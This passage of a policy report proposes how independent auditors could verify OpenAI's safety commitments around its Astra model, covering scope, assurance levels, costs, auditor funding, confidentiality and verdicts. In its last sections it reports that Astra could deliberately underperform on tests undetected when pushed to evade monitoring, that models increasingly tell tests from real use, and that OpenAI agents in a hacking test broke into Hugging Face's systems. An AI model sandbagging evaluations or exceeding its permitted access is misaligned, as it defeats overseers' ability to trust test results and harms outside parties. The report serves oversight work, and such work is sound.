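It still leaves some choices, though. The promise also covers powerful agents that OpenAI uses only internally, major changes such as letting customers retrain a model, and small updates that turn out to add a lot of capability. The advisory group decides unclear cases, so a company could avoid a check by classing a release as minor. The auditor should get a complete list of new models and changes, check every one that OpenAI treated as covered, and check a random sample of the rest to see whether OpenAI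 was right to exclude them. Finding no mistakes in a sample of 59 would rule out an error rate above about 5 percent among the exclusions, by the same arithmetic as for GNI's cases.

Timing the check is harder, because OpenAI released Astra only four weeks after concluding that it could not rule out Critical. GNI assesses companies every two or three years, and even the most thorough version of the review that Homewood and colleagues outline would happen once a year. Either review could establish that OpenAI had broken its promise, but people would already have been using the model for months.

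Brundage and colleagues would time each check according to how fast its subject changes. Auditors would examine things that change slowly, such as who makes decisions, once or twice a year. A release or a serious incident would trigger its own review, and software would continuously watch for changes to a model's settings. A favourable finding would lapse when the conditions behind it no longer held. Auditors would need lasting access to a company's records, which creates security risks, and over that time they may grow friendly with the staff.

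The rules also change quickly. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) went through five versions between February and July of that year. An auditor should judge a release by the version in force when testing began. Otherwise a company could find that a model had crossed a threshold and then change the threshold. A company that finds a real mistake in its rule could ask for an exception if it published the old wording and its reason.

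### How much assurance the promise needs

Audits vary in thoroughness, and readers need to know how thorough an audit is when they rely on it. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels and give cost estimates "with very high uncertainty".

| Level | Length | What the auditor works from | What it can miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Tests of one system, and largely the company's word for the rest | Gaps between documents and practice | $300,000 to $600,000 |
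| 2, moderate | Months | Internal records, interviews across teams, repeats of some tests | Hidden training runs, skilled fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years | Access to everything relevant, with continuous monitoring | Extremely sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, surprise inspections | Wholly new ways to cheat | Several million dollars a year |

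They recommend the first level for all companies with models near the frontier, and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they thought the third might become possible in early 2027 and the fourth in late 2027, if serious investment began soon.

OpenAI's promise falls between the second and third of these levels. At the second, an auditor could repeat the capability tests and confirm that OpenAI followed its own steps before a release. The promise to halt development matters most for the most dangerous models, but it is the hardest part to check because the auditor would have to know about every large training run, including any that OpenAI did not mention. To find those runs, the auditor would have to account for how the company used its computing power, which can be done reliably only at the third level.

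The second level also takes months. An auditor who arrived on 7 August could not have finished before Astra's release unless OpenAI had delayed it. An auditor who already had access and knew the company's systems might have checked at least the first four controls in the table in time.

Cost is a weak objection to audits for the largest companies. If six developers each had four releases a year audited at $1 million per release, the total would be $24 million a year, or $120 million over five years. Anthropic alone expects to invest $1 billion in evaluation over the same period. Cost is a stronger objection for small companies, because some of the expense doesn't shrink with the size of the company. A rule could exempt them until their models approach the thresholds.

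### Who appoints and pays the auditor

In GNI, the company picks and pays its own assessor, and the Gujarat pollution experiment gives good reason to avoid this arrangement. Brundage and colleagues list several alternatives for AI, including payment by insurers, an industry levy and a fund run by a regulator. They don't recommend one, because there is little evidence about how well they work, but they wanted progress by the end of 2026.

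A pooled fund would suit this check. Each developer would pay in according to its size, and an independent body would assign the auditor. As in Gujarat, other auditors could repeat a random 20 percent of the audits, or about five of the 24 each year. Comparing the results would show how often the first auditor had missed something, which nobody has been able to work out for GNI.

It would be difficult to find enough auditors to choose from. Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full time on outside safety evaluations of frontier AI, mostly in a handful of nonprofits and government institutes. Random assignment may therefore mean choosing between two or three organisations, each of which may have worked for the company before. There are also so few frontier developers to work for that auditors would struggle to keep each client below 10 or 15 percent of their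 fees, the level above which rules in other industries treat a client as a threat to independence.

Teams that combine accounting firms with AI evaluators would help. According to Homewood and colleagues, the big accounting firms know how to conduct compliance reviews but know little about frontier AI, while the reverse is true of evaluators such as METR. One organisation would lead the team and take responsibility for the result. Training academics as auditors, as Brundage and colleagues suggest, could enlarge the pool, though not quickly.

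Somebody also has to decide who is qualified to carry out the check. GNI leaves this to a committee of its members. Brundage and colleagues instead propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American board that has overseen the auditors of listed companies since the Enron scandal. It would set standards, inspect audits and withdraw accreditation from firms that did bad work. Many of its board members would come from outside the AI and audit industries, to keep those industries from controlling it.

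Staff of METR, Apollo Research and the testing company UL Solutions helped write that proposal, and all three organisations could gain work from it. Its diagnosis of the payment problem is still persuasive, because it criticises arrangements from which auditors profit. However, a new oversight body would probably need a law, and Astra's successors will arrive before one passes. In the meantime the pool could publish its own criteria and the name of every auditor it accepts.

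### Who writes the report, and what the company may withhold

A GNI company may draft most of its own assessment, but the auditor should write all of this one. OpenAI's staff already give the company's account of a release in the Capabilities and Safeguards Reports, so a second document in the company's words would add little. OpenAI could correct factual errors and have its objections printed beside the findings. Writing the full assessment would take the auditor more time, but the table of controls is short.

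The auditor also needs to see information that would be unsafe to publish. While OpenAI was testing Astra, the model found and exploited two previously unknown flaws in a browser component. Publishing the full test logs before the flaws were fixed would have revealed them to attackers. GNI's assessors also handle confidential information, but little of it could help someone break into other people's computers.

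Showing such material to auditors carries some risk. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents involving third parties at listed companies between 2000 and 2020. That is about 12 a year, and third parties include far more than auditors, so the figure does not suggest that audits are especially dangerous. But the theft of a model with Critical abilities could do far more damage than most leaks. The auditors could read the most sensitive files on the company's premises, on monitored machines, with each person seeing only what their work requires. These limits would slow the audit and make it harder for any one auditor to see how all the evidence fits together.

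Anthropic has a better rule than GNI's for what the public may read. Its outside reviewers see the company's risk reports with almost no redactions beyond those the law requires. They say publicly whether the redactions in the public version were justified and whether any mattered to a disagreement. They may also publish concerns about how Anthropic behaved during the review. However, Anthropic guarantees this review only when a heavily redacted report covers a model that has crossed its threshold for automating research, or when its Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one.

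OpenAI's auditor could keep a public list of everything the company withheld, with the reason and the control affected. If the company refused access without a good reason, the auditor would assume the worst about that control, as Brundage and colleagues recommend. These steps would still miss a secret order like the one Yahoo received.

### Possible verdicts and what they mean

A single verdict like GNI's doesn't show which promises a company kept. The auditor of OpenAI's promise should give a separate answer for each control: kept, broken, impossible to determine, or too vague to test. The last answer matters because Stelling and colleagues found that it is often hard to tell whether a company has kept a vague commitment. It identifies the wording as the problem, which the company can fix before the next release.

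On the public evidence about Astra, an outsider could mark the first control as kept, since OpenAI described test results before the release. The outsider could not determine whether the promise to halt development was kept. The auditor would not need a total score like those Ranking Digital Rights (RDR) publishes.

Even a full set of favourable answers would not prove that a model was safe. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to tell a test from real use, so a test can miss a dangerous ability. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) discloses that Astra could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected when researchers pushed it to evade monitoring. OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety restrictions. Still, an auditor could confirm that every promised test took place without knowing whether the model had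 shown all it could do.

Outcomes also can't settle whether a company has kept its commitment, though they sometimes could for human rights. Shi Tao's imprisonment showed that something had gone wrong at Yahoo. OpenAI's framework is meant to prevent far larger disasters, and perhaps no release has ever caused one. If each careless release had a 1 percent chance of causing such a disaster, a company could make ten and still have about a 90 percent chance of avoiding one.

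Smaller incidents are more informative. Before the Astra announcements, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI later said, citing its own tests, that the safeguards it used for customers at the time would have prevented the break-in. An auditor could check that claim and ask why the agents had been running without those safeguards.

To prevent false reassurance, the auditor should say in the first line of each report which promise it examined, at what level of assurance and for which version of the model. It should avoid the word "safe", much as GNI advises companies to avoid "pass".

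### Publication and the response to a failure

The answers on each control should be public on the day of the release or soon after, not years later as with GNI's cases. Interview notes could stay confidential. Homewood and colleagues point out that employees may speak more freely if nothing becomes public, and the nuclear industry keeps its peer reviews secret. But a company whose failures stay private has less reason to fix them. In Europe, published results showed YouTube and Twitter missing the 24-hour target, and both met it in the next test.

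The hardest choice is whether a failure should stop a release. Homewood and colleagues offer three options: no delay, a delay until the company complies in key areas, or a delay until it complies everywhere. With no delay, the audit, like RDR's scores, would depend on embarrassing the company into complying. If full compliance were required, even a missing signature would delay a model. For OpenAI's promise, the middle option would block a release until the tests are complete, the advisory group has recorded its decision and the planned safeguards are running. OpenAI would have to fix other faults by a public deadline.

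Delay has drawbacks even when the auditor is right. Defenders could use a model like Astra to find flaws before attackers do, and a competitor with weaker safeguards may release its own model first. Under its framework, OpenAI may lower its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection, but only if OpenAI says so publicly, judges that the overall risk will not meaningfully rise, and stays more protective than the competitor. An auditor should check those conditions as strictly as the original promise, since a company under commercial pressure would be tempted to use the exception.

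An auditor that can delay a release will also face heavy pressure not to, which is another reason for the company not to choose or pay it. GNI would lose dues and access by expelling a company. An auditor paid from a pool would lose nothing by failing one, and the company would still have to contribute to the pool and admit an auditor for its next release.

All of this is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. OpenAI could leave the pool, or rewrite its promise so that no test could show OpenAI had broken it. A rewrite would be harder to notice, so the pool should publish each company's controls before testing begins and mark any that the company later weakens or removes.
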